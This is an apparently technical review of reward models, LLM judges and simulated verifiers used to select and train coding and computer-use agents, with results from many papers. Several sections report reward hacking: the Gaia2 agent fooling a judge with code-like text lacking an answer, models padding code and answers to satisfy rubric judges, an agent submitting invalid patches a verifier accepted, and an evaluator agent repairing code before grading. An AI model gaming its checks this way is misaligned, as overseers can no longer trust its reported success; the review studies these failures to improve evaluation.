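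Yao, Zeng and colleagues (2026) show in *Before the Rollout Ends* that adding the same amount to every score in a group does not affect training, so a reward model need not be calibrated across tasks. To avoid amplifying noise, they subtract the mean but do not divide by the standard deviation, and they discard groups whose scores are too close together. Without the division, the wrong attempt with a score of 0.60 would get an advantage of only +0.005.

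### AUC across tasks and within a task

Another limitation of the AUC in *SWE-RM* is that it pools 32 attempts at each of 500 tasks, so at most 0.2% of the pairs of a right and a wrong attempt come from the same task. The other pairs compare attempts at different tasks, and a model can order many of those correctly just by recognising which tasks are hard.

*Disentangling Task Difficulty from Run-Level Failure in Agent Failure Prediction* (Esfandyaridoulabi, Arkoh and colleagues, 2026) uses two Django tasks to show that a predictor can have a high pooled AUC without looking at the attempts. An agent solved one task in nine of ten attempts and the other in one of ten. A predictor that gives every attempt its task's failure rate has a pooled AUC of 0.900, but its AUC within either task is 0.5, no better than guessing. On full benchmarks, such a predictor reached pooled AUCs of up to 0.945.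 The paper also cites an earlier predictor that used only task features and reached 0.841 on SWE-bench Verified. The final *SWE-RM* model reached 0.783 and 0.768 on attempts by two Qwen agents, though the agents and setups differ too much for a direct comparison.

Selection and group-based training both compare attempts at the same task, so recognising hard tasks helps with neither. Some of A's advantage in AUC may therefore be unrelated to why it worked better for training. There is some evidence that A also separated right from wrong attempts better within a task. On eight randomly chosen tasks, its scores for the two were clearly apart, while B's overlapped. But the experiment compared only two reward models, and their training data differed in several ways. A was trained on attempts by several models on several collections of tasks, with two successes for every failure, while B was trained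 only on another model's attempts on one collection, with four failures for every success. The experiment shows that selection gain alone is an unreliable guide to choosing a reward model for training, but not which property of B caused the collapse.

### What improves selection

*SWE-RM* tested how the amount of training data affects a reward model. Models trained on fewer than 5,000 trajectories could get worse at selecting an attempt as the number of candidates grew, while those trained on more than 20,000 generally kept improving. Increasing the training set from 25,000 to 100,000 trajectories barely improved selection but helped the model separate right from wrong attempts more clearly. A model trained on 500 examples had a calibration error of 0.481, about seven times that of the model trained on the most data.

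The ratio of successes to failures in the training data mostly affected calibration. The researchers tested it on two agents, Qwen3-Coder-Flash and the stronger Qwen3-Coder-Max. Changing the ratio from 2:1 to 1:8 raised the calibration error from 0.080 to 0.349 on Flash and from 0.121 to 0.541 on Max, but changed the resolve rate after selection by less than two points. They adopted 2:1, though 1:4 gave slightly better selection on Max (71.8% against 71.0%). Base rates probably explain part of the calibration result. A model trained on eight failures for every success tends to predict that most attempts will fail, but Flash and Max pass on about 52% and 67% of their attempts.

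Context length, the amount of text a model can read at once, made a bigger difference to selection:

| Context length (tokens) | Share of attempts the model could score | Resolve rate, best of 32 |
|---|---|---|
| 16,000 | 0.5% | 66.8% |
| 32,000 | 12.5% | 67.4% |
| 64,000 | 88.3% | 70.6% |
| 128,000 | 99.5% | 73.0% |
| 256,000 | 100% | 74.4% |

A reward model with a short context can't score a long attempt, so that attempt can't be selected even if it is correct. The last doubling of the context length let the model score only another 0.5% of attempts but raised the resolve rate by 1.4 points, or seven tasks, so some of that gain may be noise.

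The researchers then compared the final model with earlier verifiers, each choosing among 32 attempts. Agentless and one version of DeepSWE rank patches by running model-written tests, while another version of DeepSWE scores attempts without running them.

| Verifier | Qwen3-Coder-Flash | Qwen3-Coder-Max |
|---|---|---|
| None (a single attempt) | 51.6% | 67.0% |
| Agentless (runs tests) | 52.6% | 65.0% |
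| DeepSWE (runs tests) | 54.6% | 67.6% |
| DeepSWE (reward model) | 53.2% | 66.2% |
| SWE-Gym verifier (reward model) | 51.2% | 65.4% |
| SWE-RM (reward model) | 62.0% | 74.6% |

The gains of 10.4 and 7.6 points are large, and they can't come from recognising hard tasks, because each reward model chose among attempts at the same task. But the older reward models were at a disadvantage, since the SWE-Gym verifier has a context of 32,000 tokens and probably couldn't read most of these attempts in full. The figures also don't show that reading attempts works better than running good tests, because the execution-based verifiers in the table used only model-written tests.

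### Why more attempts can make selection worse

Each extra attempt gives the agent another chance to find a correct solution, which can't hurt if the verifier is perfect. But if the verifier is imperfect, each attempt also adds a chance that it will accept a wrong solution.

The simplest case is a verifier that only accepts or rejects. *Sample, Mix, or Verify?* (2026) shows that with few attempts such a verifier works almost as well as a perfect one, but with many attempts the success rate reaches a ceiling. If an attempt is right with probability *p* and the developer submits an accepted attempt at random, the ceiling is the share of accepted attempts that are right:

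$$\frac{p\,(1-\rho^-)}{p\,(1-\rho^-) + (1-p)\,\rho^+}$$

If the reward model wrongly accepts 10% of failed attempts and wrongly rejects 10% of successful ones, the ceiling is 69% for a task that the agent solves one time in five. For a task it solves one time in a hundred, the ceiling is 8%, and nearly all the accepted attempts are false positives, however many attempts the agent makes. *Mining or Synthesis?* (2026) draws the same conclusion for mathematics problems, where an answer accepted only after many failures is more likely to be wrong.

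*Prompt Dominance and Asymmetric Verifier Costs* (2026) measured how much verifier errors reduce accuracy on GSM8K, a set of school-level maths problems. A small model answered 20.9% of them correctly in one attempt. A perfect verifier choosing among 32 answers raised this to 77.2%. When the researchers flipped 10% of the verifier's verdicts, accuracy fell to 53.1%, erasing more than 40% of the gain. With 30% flipped, it fell to 28.7%, below the 45.5% the model got by submitting its most common answer without a verifier.

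When a reward model, which gives a score instead of a verdict, selects among attempts, the success rate can rise and then fall as the number of attempts grows. *Tail Competition Explains Scaling in Best-of-N Sampling for Verifiable Problems* (Yano, Ishibashi and Oyamada, 2026) explains this by comparing the best score of any right attempt with the best score of any wrong one. With two attempts, selection beats a single attempt if a right attempt outscores a wrong one more than half the time, that is, if the AUC within the task is above 0.5. With hundreds of attempts, the success rate depends only on the extreme scores.

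Suppose the scores of right attempts follow a normal distribution with mean $\mu_c$ and standard deviation $\sigma_c$, and those of wrong attempts one with $\mu_w$ and $\sigma_w$. (Scores between 0 and 1 can be converted to log-odds, which have no upper limit, without changing their order.) The highest of *n* such scores is roughly $\mu + \sigma\sqrt{2\ln n}$. If right attempts score higher on average but wrong attempts vary more, the wrong ones catch up at about

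$$n^\star = \exp\left(\frac{(\mu_c-\mu_w)^2}{2(\sigma_w-\sigma_c)^2}\right)$$

For example, suppose the scores of right attempts have a mean of 1 and a standard deviation of 0.6, and those of wrong attempts have a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. Then $n^\star$ is about 23. At 5 attempts, the best right score is about 2.1 and the best wrong score about 1.8. At 200, they are about 3.0 and 3.3, so the reward model will tend to select a wrong attempt. The formula leaves out how often the agent is right, so it gives only a rough idea of when to stop.

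Yano and colleagues tested the theory on 2,878 pairs of a problem and a model, with 10,000 answers for each pair and problems from mathematics and competitive programming. In most settings right answers scored higher on average, but the scores of wrong answers often varied more. Selection with real reward models often improved slowly, levelled off or got worse as the number of answers grew.

Those results were for single answers, and long agent attempts may behave differently. But the *SWE-RM* models trained on little data also got worse at choosing an attempt when they had more candidates. The researchers suggest this happens because a larger pool is more likely to contain an attempt unlike anything in the training data, and one such attempt is enough to spoil the choice if the model mistakenly gives it a high score.

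The best number of attempts also depends on the penalty for a wrong solution. *The Limits of Inference Scaling Through Resampling* (2024) calculates that if the penalty for submitting a wrong solution is ten times the reward for a right one, the best number of attempts is zero for almost all the models it examined.

### Scoring an unfinished attempt

A coding agent may take a hundred steps before anyone can test its patch, so some models try to predict the final reward partway through. They use the trajectory so far to estimate the probability that the attempt will succeed if the same agent continues. OpenHands Critic, for example, learned to estimate this from trajectories with known test results.

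Yao and colleagues' method, Contextual Early Reward (CER), uses a language model as a judge without training it for the role. The agent produces eight partial attempts of 20 steps each. The judge compares them and writes a weighted checklist for that task and stage, using stored lessons about past judging errors. It then scores every partial attempt on the same checklist, and the agent continues the best ones for another 20 steps. At the end, the agent finishes only the selected attempt.

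The researchers tested CER on SWE-bench Verified with two agents, Nemotron 3 Ultra and Qwen 3.6 27B:

| Method | Nemotron: resolve rate | Nemotron: tokens per task | Qwen: resolve rate | Qwen: tokens per task |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random attempt | 58.6% | 3.2 million | 64.5% | 0.6 million |
| SWE-RM, eight finished attempts | 61.6% | 25.7 million | 67.6% | 5.3 million |
| CER, 20 steps | 64.8% | 4.0 million | 68.6% | 1.9 million |
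| CER, 60 steps | 67.6% | 9.1 million | 71.4% | 5.0 million |
| Perfect choice among eight finished attempts | 76.2% | 25.2 million | 78.6% | 5.1 million |

CER did better than SWE-RM at a lower cost, but the comparison mixes the effect of scoring attempts with the effect of guiding the search. SWE-RM chose among eight independent attempts, while CER also directed the search towards promising ones. The 60-step result for Qwen is hardly an early prediction, since at least one candidate had submitted a patch on 483 of the 500 tasks by then. On tasks where no candidate had finished at 20 steps, CER led SWE-RM by 3.5 points with Nemotron and by 0.7 with Qwen.

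Esfandyaridoulabi and colleagues are more pessimistic about early prediction. When they compared repeated attempts by the same agent at the same task, early monitors had an AUC of only 0.50 to 0.55. Stopping attempts that looked bad saved resources only once the AUC reached about 0.84 to 0.93. The two results are compatible, because CER compares partial attempts side by side and needs only slight predictive accuracy to choose among them, whereas a monitor has to judge an individual attempt correctly before stopping it. When Yao and colleagues had the judge score each Qwen attempt separately, the resolve rate at 20 steps fell from 73% to 65% on a sample of 100 tasks.

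The first few steps also contain little to judge. In a sample of 500 attempts by a smaller Qwen model, the median attempt first edited code at step 22 and first checked an edit at step 28. The number of correct files the agent had opened predicted success poorly, with a peak AUC of 0.608, because agents often find the right file but write an incorrect fix.

Scores from different stages of an attempt are not comparable. Yao and colleagues scored 500 Nemotron attempts separately every ten steps. The average score rose from 0.431 at step 10 to 0.852 at step 100, although the final outcomes were the same. The judge gave higher scores without becoming more accurate, so a developer could not use them to reward progress from one step to the next.

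Early scores can still serve as a training reward. Yao and colleagues trained a 9-billion-parameter Qwen model on the first 40 steps of each attempt, using checklists that GPT-5.6 Sol wrote after seeing test results from earlier attempts at the same tasks. The trained model resolved 51.6% of held-out tasks, compared with 49.7% for the same model trained on complete attempts with test-based rewards, and its training used 52.7% fewer tokens. The margin is small, and the reported confidence intervals do not account for variation between training runs. Each run also had only 250 training tasks, so few that training with test rewards soon stopped helping.

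### When the agent or its tools change

A reward model may do worse on attempts by agents, or with tools, that were not in its training data. The clearest evidence comes from Pan and colleagues, whose verifier, when trained only on attempts by GPT-4o and Claude, levelled off at a resolve rate of about 22% when choosing among the Qwen agent's attempts. The agent resolved 20.6% without selection. Adding the Qwen agent's own attempts to the training data raised the rate to 27% with eight candidates.

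SWE-RM may have the same weakness. It was trained on attempts by Qwen3-Coder models and Claude in the OpenHands and SWE-agent tool setups, while Yao and colleagues tested it on newer agents in a third setup, mini-SWE-agent. They suggest that this change hurt its performance, noting that it trailed CER by more with Nemotron (6.0 points) than with Qwen 3.6 (3.8 points), which is closer to its training data. But SWE-RM beat a random choice by about the same amount with both agents, 3.0 and 3.1 points. The original paper reported much larger gains of 7.6 and 10.4 points, though SWE-RM chose from 32 attempts in those tests instead of eight.

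In reinforcement learning, every update changes how the agent behaves. The checklists that Yao and colleagues used for training agreed with the test results on 72.9% of held-out pairs from earlier attempts, but on an average of 60.9% of pairs that the agent produced during training. The researchers caution that the figures are not directly comparable, and they list the agent's drift away from those earlier attempts among the differences.

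## Judges that read the result and judges that operate it

A coding agent builds a contact page with a form and a Send button. The page looks right, but its script attaches the submit action to a button named `send-btn`, while the button on the page is named `sendButton`, so clicking it does nothing. The page has no tests, so an LLM judge has to decide whether the agent completed the task.

Whether the judge can find the fault depends on what it sees. A screenshot doesn't help, because a working version of the page would look the same. The source code contains the mismatch, but the judge has to notice it and work out what the browser would do. A program could also fill in the fields, click Send in a real browser and give the judge a recording that shows nothing happening after the click. The judge would still be a model, but it would be using evidence from execution.

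### Faults outside the judge's view

A judge that reads only the customer's request and the agent's final reply can seem to detect faults that neither one reveals. In *trajectory-judge*, Mohammadi (2026) took correct runs from a simulated support desk and inserted a one-step fault into each. Four types of fault left the final reply unchanged. A judge that saw only the request and reply flagged between 34% and 76% of these faulty runs, depending on the type, but it flagged the clean runs just as often because their text was identical. Mohammadi recommends reporting the flag rate on faulty runs minus the rate on the clean runs they came from, which here is zero. When told to check each step, the same model flagged every fault of these four types and none of 100 clean runs. Real agents' mistakes are probably harder to spot than faults planted in a scripted support desk.

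*The Verification Horizon* describes the Qwen Team's static judge, which reads both screenshots and source code. It scores each web page against a checklist averaging 25.9 items, of which 37.7% concern function. One version of its instructions lists missing event handlers and wrong element names as problems to look for, and includes the caveat that "Dynamic behaviors can only be verified via code."

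The team tested this judge on 671 web tasks and eight models. Its ranking of the models was close to the human ranking, with a rank correlation of 0.81 or 0.905 depending on the model behind the judge. In head-to-head comparisons, however, it agreed with people only 34–41% of the time, and guessing would score about 33% if a tie counts as a third outcome. Ranking models averages over hundreds of tasks, which cancels many of the judge's errors. Selection and group-based training compare attempts at a single task, so they don't benefit from this averaging.

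### Operating the page

The team's interactive judge works in four steps:

1. A program loads the page and extracts its structure, including the labelled elements that a screen reader would use. The system also draws up a checklist of critical requirements and another of details.
2. A model writes the complete list of actions in one go, for example: fill in the name, the email address and the message, then click Send. It chooses from a fixed set of operations such as clicking, scrolling, hovering and pressing keys.
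3. Playwright, a tool for controlling browsers by program, carries out the actions. It records the screen, changes to the page's structure and any error messages.
4. A judge model receives frames from the recording along with the source code and scores the page against the checklists.

The team plans all the actions in advance because an agent that chose each click after seeing the last result would cost more and could compound its mistakes. But a fixed plan can't adapt, so if the contact page opens an unexpected cookie notice, the remaining clicks may miss and a working form may fail the test.

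The team compared this judge with two static ones, called visual and hybrid, as rewards for reinforcement learning. The model trained with the interactive judge scored higher on test tasks, and its code stayed about the same length. With the static judges, the model learned to raise its score by writing more and more styling code and JavaScript. This would be expected if a judge cannot check whether features work, because a long validation script makes the contact page look more complete even if the Send button does nothing. These results come from training curves at one company. The interactive judge also reads the source code, so padding could still influence it.

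The team also used the interactive judge to filter training data. An intermediate version of Qwen3.7-Plus made four attempts at each task, and the team fine-tuned it on attempts that the judge selected. Its score in a human evaluation of web pages rose from 78 to 84, and its rating on an automated benchmark rose from 1509 to 1545. The human evaluation is the more independent result because the interactive judge also grades the benchmark. The team compared the fine-tuned model only with the model before fine-tuning, not with one fine-tuned on attempts chosen at random or by a static judge, so it is unclear how much of the gain came from having the judge operate the pages.

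A similar experiment with complete software projects did include a random control. An evaluator agent inspected each project and scored it against the specification. Fine-tuning a smaller Qwen model on 9,139 attempts that the evaluator approved raised the model's score from 11.41 to 23.52, while fine-tuning on the same number of randomly chosen attempts raised it to 21.61. Most of the gain therefore came from fine-tuning itself rather than from the evaluator's selection, and the same may be true of the rise from 78 to 84. Fine-tuning on all 19,050 available attempts, without the evaluator, raised the score slightly more, to 24.75, but used more computation.

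This evaluator could run code but often didn't. Instead, it read the source and passed plausible code that was wrong. When it did write tests, they mostly covered individual functions, so it didn't catch projects that could not load. Sometimes it repaired the code before grading it, or found a reason to disregard a failed test. Three rounds of better instructions raised the share of tasks on which it picked the best attempt from 57.9% to 67.4%. A fourth round, which added more rules, lowered it to 59.6%.

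### Rewards from a checklist

Even with good evidence, a judge can misapply a rubric, or the rubric can contain the wrong criteria. In *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026) separated these two problems, using medical and science questions rather than agent tasks. Each question had its own list of weighted criteria. An LLM judge marked each criterion as met or not, and the reward was the weighted share of criteria met.

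The researchers trained a small Qwen model with GRPO, using either GPT-4o-mini or GPT-OSS-120B as the judge. They compared the judges' verdicts with those of three stronger models, GPT-5.4, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6. Before training, GPT-4o-mini agreed with the majority of this panel on 83% of medical criteria and 76% of science criteria, while GPT-OSS-120B agreed with it on 92% of both.

Every 25 training steps, the researchers looked at the criteria that the training judge now accepted but had rejected at the previous check. The exploitation rate is the weighted share of these that all three panel members reject:

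$$E_t = \frac{\sum_k w_k N_k J_k}{\sum_k w_k N_k}$$

Here $w_k$ is the weight of criterion *k*, $N_k$ is 1 if the judge has newly credited it, and $J_k$ is 1 if the whole panel rejects it. If the judge newly credits ten criteria of equal weight and the panel unanimously rejects four of them, the rate is 40%. The measure is conservative because a criterion does not count as wrong if even one panel member accepts it.

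| Training judge | Medical questions | Science questions |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | rose from 39% to 65% | rose from 63% to 75% |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 15–21%, no upward trend | 19–28%, no upward trend |

The increase is more informative than the starting level, because a judge that gives inconsistent verdicts on similar answers also produces new credits. In training with GPT-4o-mini, the reward kept rising while the panel's scores levelled off. On HealthBench, a separate medical benchmark, the model trained with GPT-4o-mini peaked at step 200 and had lost a quarter of its gain by step 450. The model trained with GPT-OSS-120B was still improving when training ended.

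The judges differed more during training than their accuracy beforehand suggested. Before training, GPT-4o-mini had about twice the false-positive rate of GPT-OSS-120B on medical criteria (10.3% against 4.8%) and nearly four times the rate on science criteria (19.8% against 5.5%). During training, it gave about seven times as many wrong credits, even though the researchers used a stricter definition of "wrong" for that count.

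In 36% of the cases where a judge wrongly gave credit, it accepted an answer that met only part of a compound requirement. On the contact page, this would be like marking "checks the email address and shows an error message" as met when the page only checks the address. In another 35%, the judge credited something the answer hadn't stated, and in 29% it accepted something only loosely related. The stronger judge made fewer mistakes, but the proportions were nearly the same for both.

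Mahmoud and colleagues also found a way to detect the problem without a panel. They had the model write answers with the rubric in its prompt, then measured how much the probability it assigned to those answers fell when the rubric was removed. This drop shrinks as the model learns the rubric. In all four runs, it was smallest within 100 steps of the peak in the panel's score, while the training reward peaked at or near the end of the run.

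A stronger judge doesn't correct for a bad rubric. The panel of three models compared answers from the original model with those from the model trained with GPT-OSS-120B on medical questions. The panel preferred the trained model on 85.8% of the questions when it used the rubric, but preferred the original on 78.4% when it didn't. On a seven-point scale, training improved completeness by 1.07 points but reduced factual correctness by 0.85, relevance by 1.10 and conciseness by 2.91.

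The rubrics may explain this, because criteria that reward an answer for containing something carried 90.2% of the weight, while criteria that penalise errors or unwanted content carried 8.6%. Adding facts, disclaimers and headings is therefore likely to raise an answer's score even if some of the additions are wrong. During training, the share of "contain" criteria that the model met rose from 27.6% to 42.5%, while the share for the other group fell slightly. A judge that applied these rubrics perfectly would still reward the padding. Similarly, a judge whose checklist requires three fields, a button and clear labels, but not that the message arrives, would pass the broken contact page even after clicking Send.

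The stronger judge reduced the loss in overall quality from 2.26 points with GPT-4o-mini to 0.95 on medical questions, and from 1.65 to 0.31 on science. The explanation based on weights is plausible but rests on correlations, since the researchers did not retrain the model with a rebalanced rubric.

### How an agent overloaded a judge in Gaia2

The Gaia2 verifier was far more precise than a language model judging whole attempts, even though Froger and colleagues used the same model, Llama 3.3 70B, for both. Most of the difference therefore came from how they divided the work, leaving the model only free text to judge.

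In Gaia2's search tasks, the only change the agent has to make is to send the user a message with the answer, so the verdict depends heavily on a judge model's comparison of that message with a reference answer. When Froger and colleagues used an early version of the verifier as a reward, the agent learned to exploit this comparison by filling its messages with increasingly complex code-like text. In one case, it had to find the contact who shared the most calendar events with the user. The judge accepted a message that announced a result and followed it with a long chain of nested template commands for counting attendees, but never gave a name.

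The team added a second model-based check, the same for every task, on the style of the message, and this stopped the exploit in follow-up experiments. It may not stop other exploits, since other judges have been fooled by as little as a single token. Froger and colleagues measured the verifier's precision on labelled attempts from agents running the benchmark, which are a poor guide to what an agent might try after thousands of updates against the verifier.

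### Agreement with people on web and computer tasks

Developers often report high agreement between their judges and human reviewers. The judge in *CUA-Universe* (2026), which covers 16 computer applications, agreed with people on 97.0% of attempts after weighting. Of the 480 attempts it accepted, 475 were full successes and five were partial successes. On the mobile tasks in *iPrefBench* (2026), the judge agreed with people on 95.7% of individual rubric criteria. If a task had five criteria and the disagreements were independent, the judge would agree with people on all five about 80% of the time. The judge that filters training data in *ANCHOR* (2026) agreed with people on 87 of 100 attempts.

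People also disagree about verdicts. In *Benchmarking LLM Judges for Mobile Agent Evaluation* (2026), pairs of annotators agreed on 88.4% of verdicts across 931 attempts before discussing them. Explaining a verdict is harder still. In *How Benchmarks Mis-Score Computer-Use Agents* (2026), two models labelled 150 attempts and disagreed about the verdict or the type of failure on 74 of them.

Studies that compare several judges on the same attempts report less favourable results. *AgentRewardBench* (2025) compared judges with expert labels on 1,302 attempts at web tasks. *The Art of Building Verifiers for Computer Use Agents* (Rosset, Sharma and colleagues, 2026) reports that no judge's precision exceeded 70%. The labels may partly explain this, since Rosset and colleagues reviewed 30 attempts that the experts had marked as successful and considered eight of them failures under their own guidelines.

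Their own judge, the Universal Verifier, reads attempts without operating anything. It writes a checklist before seeing the attempt, selects the most relevant screenshots for each item, and makes a separate pass for unrequested side effects such as an extra item in a shopping cart. The researchers compared it with two earlier judges on 140 attempts with in-house labels and 106 with labels from outside annotators:

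| Judge and underlying model | In-house labels: false positives / false negatives | Outside labels: false positives / false negatives |
|---|---|---|
| WebVoyager, GPT-4o | 45% / 24% | 60% / 12% |
| WebVoyager, GPT-5.2 | 10% / 44% | 28% / 18% |
| WebJudge, o4-mini | 22% / 33% | 40% / 12% |
| WebJudge, GPT-5.2 | 7% / 57% | 26% / 29% |
| Universal Verifier, GPT-5.2 | 1% / 32% | 8% / 31% |

Replacing the older models with GPT-5.2 cut false positives but made the judges reject more successful attempts. The Universal Verifier did better with the same model, which suggests that how evidence is selected matters as well as the model's ability. But its designer developed it over 32 experiments on the in-house attempts, so the 1% figure is probably optimistic and the 8% figure a better guide.

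Even an 8% false positive rate can let through many failures when most attempts fail. The reported accuracy implies that about 17% of the attempts in the outside set succeeded. At that rate, roughly a third of the attempts the Universal Verifier accepted were failures, compared with about three-quarters for WebVoyager with GPT-4o.

A low success rate also makes raw agreement misleading, since a judge that rejected every attempt would be right 83% of the time. Cohen's kappa corrects for this:

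$$\kappa = \frac{p_o - p_e}{1 - p_e}$$

Here $p_o$ is the observed agreement and $p_e$ is the agreement expected by chance. The judge that rejects everything has a kappa of 0, and perfect agreement gives 1. The Universal Verifier's kappa on the outside set was 0.58, about the same as between human annotators (0.53–0.57). It was 0.39 against the verdicts annotators gave before seeing the verifier's reasoning, and 0.63 against those they gave afterward. Nearly all the annotators who changed their verdicts changed them from success to failure. They may have recognised failures they had missed, or deferred to a confident explanation.

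Cui, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic Reward Modeling*, tested whether a judge does better if it can operate the computer. Their verifier, VAGEN, starts with the last screenshot and a summary of the agent's actions. If those are inconclusive, it looks at earlier screenshots, and only then runs commands or clicks through the applications itself. Unlike Qwen's planned list of actions, each check can depend on the result of the last. The researchers compared it with earlier methods on 361 desktop tasks from OSWorld-Verified, using Claude Sonnet 4.5 as the judge throughout and human verdicts as the reference:

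| Evidence available to the judge | Claude Sonnet 4.5 as agent: accuracy / precision | UI-TARS-1.5-7B as agent: accuracy / precision |
|---|---|---|
| Last screenshot (DigiRL) | 73.8% / 85.7% | 79.8% / 68.4% |
| Last 15 screenshots (ZeroGUI) | 83.7% / 87.1% | 86.7% / 76.6% |
| Last 15 screenshots and all actions (FullTrajEval) | 84.7% / 87.7% | 85.3% / 74.8% |
| Mainly live checks (ProRe) | 87.3% / 90.0% | 88.4% / 80.2% |
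| Full record and live checks (VAGEN) | 92.9% / 94.0% | 93.4% / 88.5% |

These methods differ in more than the evidence they use, so the most useful result comes from removing only VAGEN's ability to act. Its accuracy fell from 83.1% to 78.5% on the Claude agent's attempts and from 85.0% to 79.2% on UI-TARS's attempts. Screenshots may not show a saved file or a changed setting, just as the contact page's fault is invisible until someone clicks Send.

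Those two comparisons start from lower figures than the table because they used the benchmark's test scripts as the reference, and the scripts reject some correct attempts. The scripts failed 38% of the UI-TARS attempts that VAGEN accepted, while human reviewers failed only 11.5%, so most of VAGEN's apparent false positives were errors in the scripts.

The advantage carried over to training. Cui and colleagues trained UI-TARS with each judge as the reward, using about 6,000 synthetic tasks and groups of 16 attempts. Its success rate on OSWorld-Verified rose from 22.4% to 34.3% with VAGEN. It reached 30.5% with ProRe and less with the judges that only read the record.

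A judge that operates the result has practical problems that a judge that only reads it avoids. It needs the environment as the agent left it, and restoring that state from saved copies of the virtual machine is slow and takes a lot of storage. It can also alter the evidence, for example by submitting a form or overwriting a file. So when Cui and colleagues ran several checks on the same attempt, they restricted VAGEN to actions that left the evidence intact.

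## Simulated environments: when a model writes the tool's reply

In a simulated environment, a language model writes the tool's replies, such as the error message that Python would print when the agent reproduces the `kernS` crash. If a model also writes the final verdict, the agent can complete a whole attempt without running any of the project's code.

An agent may recover from an error in the model's reply, but not from an error in the verdict, because the verdict comes after the agent's last action. Suppose the agent has fixed `kernS` correctly, but the model replies with the old crash. The agent may undo the fix. It may also reread the function or run a second script, and either could help it recover.

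### The parts of SWE-World

Many of a coding agent's commands, such as listing a directory, searching for a function or editing a line, need only the project's files and don't run its code. SWE-World, a system built by Sun and colleagues, actually runs these commands in a sandbox without the project's dependencies. They need few resources, and a model that simulated them might invent files.

A second component, the transition model, handles commands that execute project code, such as a reproduction script or a test run. It returns the printed output, any error text and an exit code (a number indicating success or failure). Its input includes the command, the code to run and the agent's current patch. It also includes the reference patch and a short analysis of the bug, neither of which the agent sees. Another model, GLM-4.6, writes the analysis in advance from the reference patch, the developers'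 discussion and the hidden tests. The transition model is instructed to compare the agent's patch with the reference and, if the two are functionally equivalent, to produce the output the reference would give.

Because the transition model returns only text and an exit code, a simulated script can't create a file. If the agent runs a Django command that generates a database migration, the reply may include a message that a new file was created, even though the file is missing from the next directory listing.

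The third component, the simulated verifier, receives the same kinds of information as the transition model, plus the hidden tests. It writes its reasoning, then a report of which tests pass and fail, and finally a reward of 1 if every required test passes or 0 otherwise. It works from the patch and the tests, whereas reward models that output only a score usually read the agent's trajectory.

To train both models, Sun and colleagues ran agents in real containers on tasks from SWE-Gym, R2E-Gym and SWE-rebench, and recorded each command's output and the final test results. This produced 26,000 examples for the transition model and 21,000 for the verifier, the latter split evenly between passes and failures. They also wanted the models to reason before answering, so they gave a large Qwen model the true result and had it write a derivation as if it did not know the answer. An LLM judge removed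 derivations that were invalid or gave the result away. The researchers then fine-tuned Qwen2.5 models with 32 and 72 billion parameters on this data.

### What simulated replies cost an agent

To measure the effect of wrong replies alone, Sun and colleagues ran one agent, MiniMax-M2.1, on SWE-bench Verified and changed only the source of the replies to its execution commands. They graded every final patch with real tests.

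| Source of the replies | Resolve rate |
|---|---|
| Real containers | 68.4% |
| Trained transition model, 72 billion parameters | 60.2% |
| GLM-4.7, with instructions only | 59.4% |
| MiniMax-M2.1, with instructions only | 56.2% |
| Trained transition model, 32 billion parameters | 55.2% |

With the best simulator, the agent solved 41 fewer of the 500 tasks than with real replies, a drop of 8.2 percentage points. It still solved most of the tasks it could solve with real replies, so many simulation errors were probably harmless or recoverable. But the simulators had the reference patch for each task. A new bug would have no such patch, so the drop would probably be larger.

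The smaller transition model did worse than two general models that had no special training, but Sun and colleagues still used it to train their agents as a compromise between accuracy and speed.

### How often the simulated verdict is wrong

The researchers compared the verifier's verdicts with real test results on held-out attempts at SWE-bench Verified. Accuracy, precision and recall together determine the false positive rate, which the last column adds:

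| Verifier | Accuracy | Precision | Recall | Failed attempts accepted (calculated) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MiniMax-M2.1, instructions only | 0.740 | 0.709 | 0.891 | 44% |
| GLM-4.7, instructions only | 0.768 | 0.763 | 0.836 | 31% |
| Trained verifier, 32 billion | 0.754 | 0.779 | 0.770 | 27% |
| Trained verifier, 72 billion | 0.770 | 0.780 | 0.807 | 27% |

The trained verifiers were hardly more accurate than GLM-4.7, but they accepted fewer wrong patches, which matters more in reinforcement learning. They still accepted about a quarter of failed attempts, even when given the reference patch and the hidden tests.

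About 55% of the attempts in this comparison passed the real tests, and a pass rate that high makes the verifier's precision higher. If an agent solves a task one time in five and the 32-billion-parameter verifier makes errors at the same rates, only about 42% of the attempts the verifier rewards will be correct.

Reasoning in writing before answering raised the verifier's accuracy from 0.578 to 0.712 when it was trained on 4,000 examples. In the transition model, reasoning raised the fixed agent's resolve rate only from 55.2% to 56.0%. Sun and colleagues explain that an agent can work around small mistakes in a printed message, while one misread test can flip the entire reward. The two experiments used different measures and amounts of data, but their results fit the idea that wrong verdicts do more damage than wrong replies.

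### Training agents on simulated attempts

Sun and colleagues compared simulated and real data for fine-tuning. They used the same expert agents to produce 5,700 trajectories in real containers and another 5,700 in the simulator. A model fine-tuned on the simulated set resolved 52.2% of tasks, and one fine-tuned on the real set resolved 51.4%. The difference is four tasks, far too few to show that simulated data is better, but the two sources seem about equally useful. Adding 3,600 container trajectories to the simulated set raised the result to 53.8%.

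Imperfect replies unsurprisingly did little harm here, since the student model learned to imitate the expert's thoughts and actions and did not learn from the replies directly. A sensible reaction to an invented error message is still a useful example. The simulated verifier also selected which attempts to keep, and if its precision was similar to that in the table, about a fifth of them would have failed the real tests. As with rejection fine-tuning on real results, the filtering happened once, before training, so the student could not learn to produce more attempts that the verifier wrongly accepts.

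Sun and colleagues used reinforcement learning to continue training a fine-tuned 32-billion-parameter model, with the simulator supplying every execution reply and every reward. The model's resolve rate rose from 52.0% to 55.0%, a gain of 15 tasks. A 4-billion-parameter model improved from 25.6% to 30.0%, a gain of 22 tasks. They graded the final patches with real tests, so the verifier's mistakes did not inflate these scores. The paper reports no repeated runs that would show how much the gains vary.

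In a comparison run, the researchers replaced the verifier with one that gave its answer without written reasoning. After step 20, the agent's attempts became far shorter because it had learned to submit quick, invalid patches that the verifier accepted. In the main run, the reward rose steadily and attempts shortened only gradually.

Sun and colleagues identify the hacking from the collapse in length and do not plot real test results for that run. An agent that exploits a verifier also collects more reward, so a smooth reward curve doesn't prove that a run was free of hacking. The 3-point gain on real tests is better evidence that the agent learned something useful in the main run, though it doesn't rule out milder exploitation during training.

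### Did execution become unnecessary?

Sun and colleagues describe their training pipeline as entirely free of containers. This is accurate for the agent's training loop, but the simulator learned from thousands of container runs. The approach could still be worthwhile if a developer does those runs once and then trains many agents on other projects. It would be less worthwhile if new agents or unfamiliar projects required new runs, and the experiments did not test whether they do.

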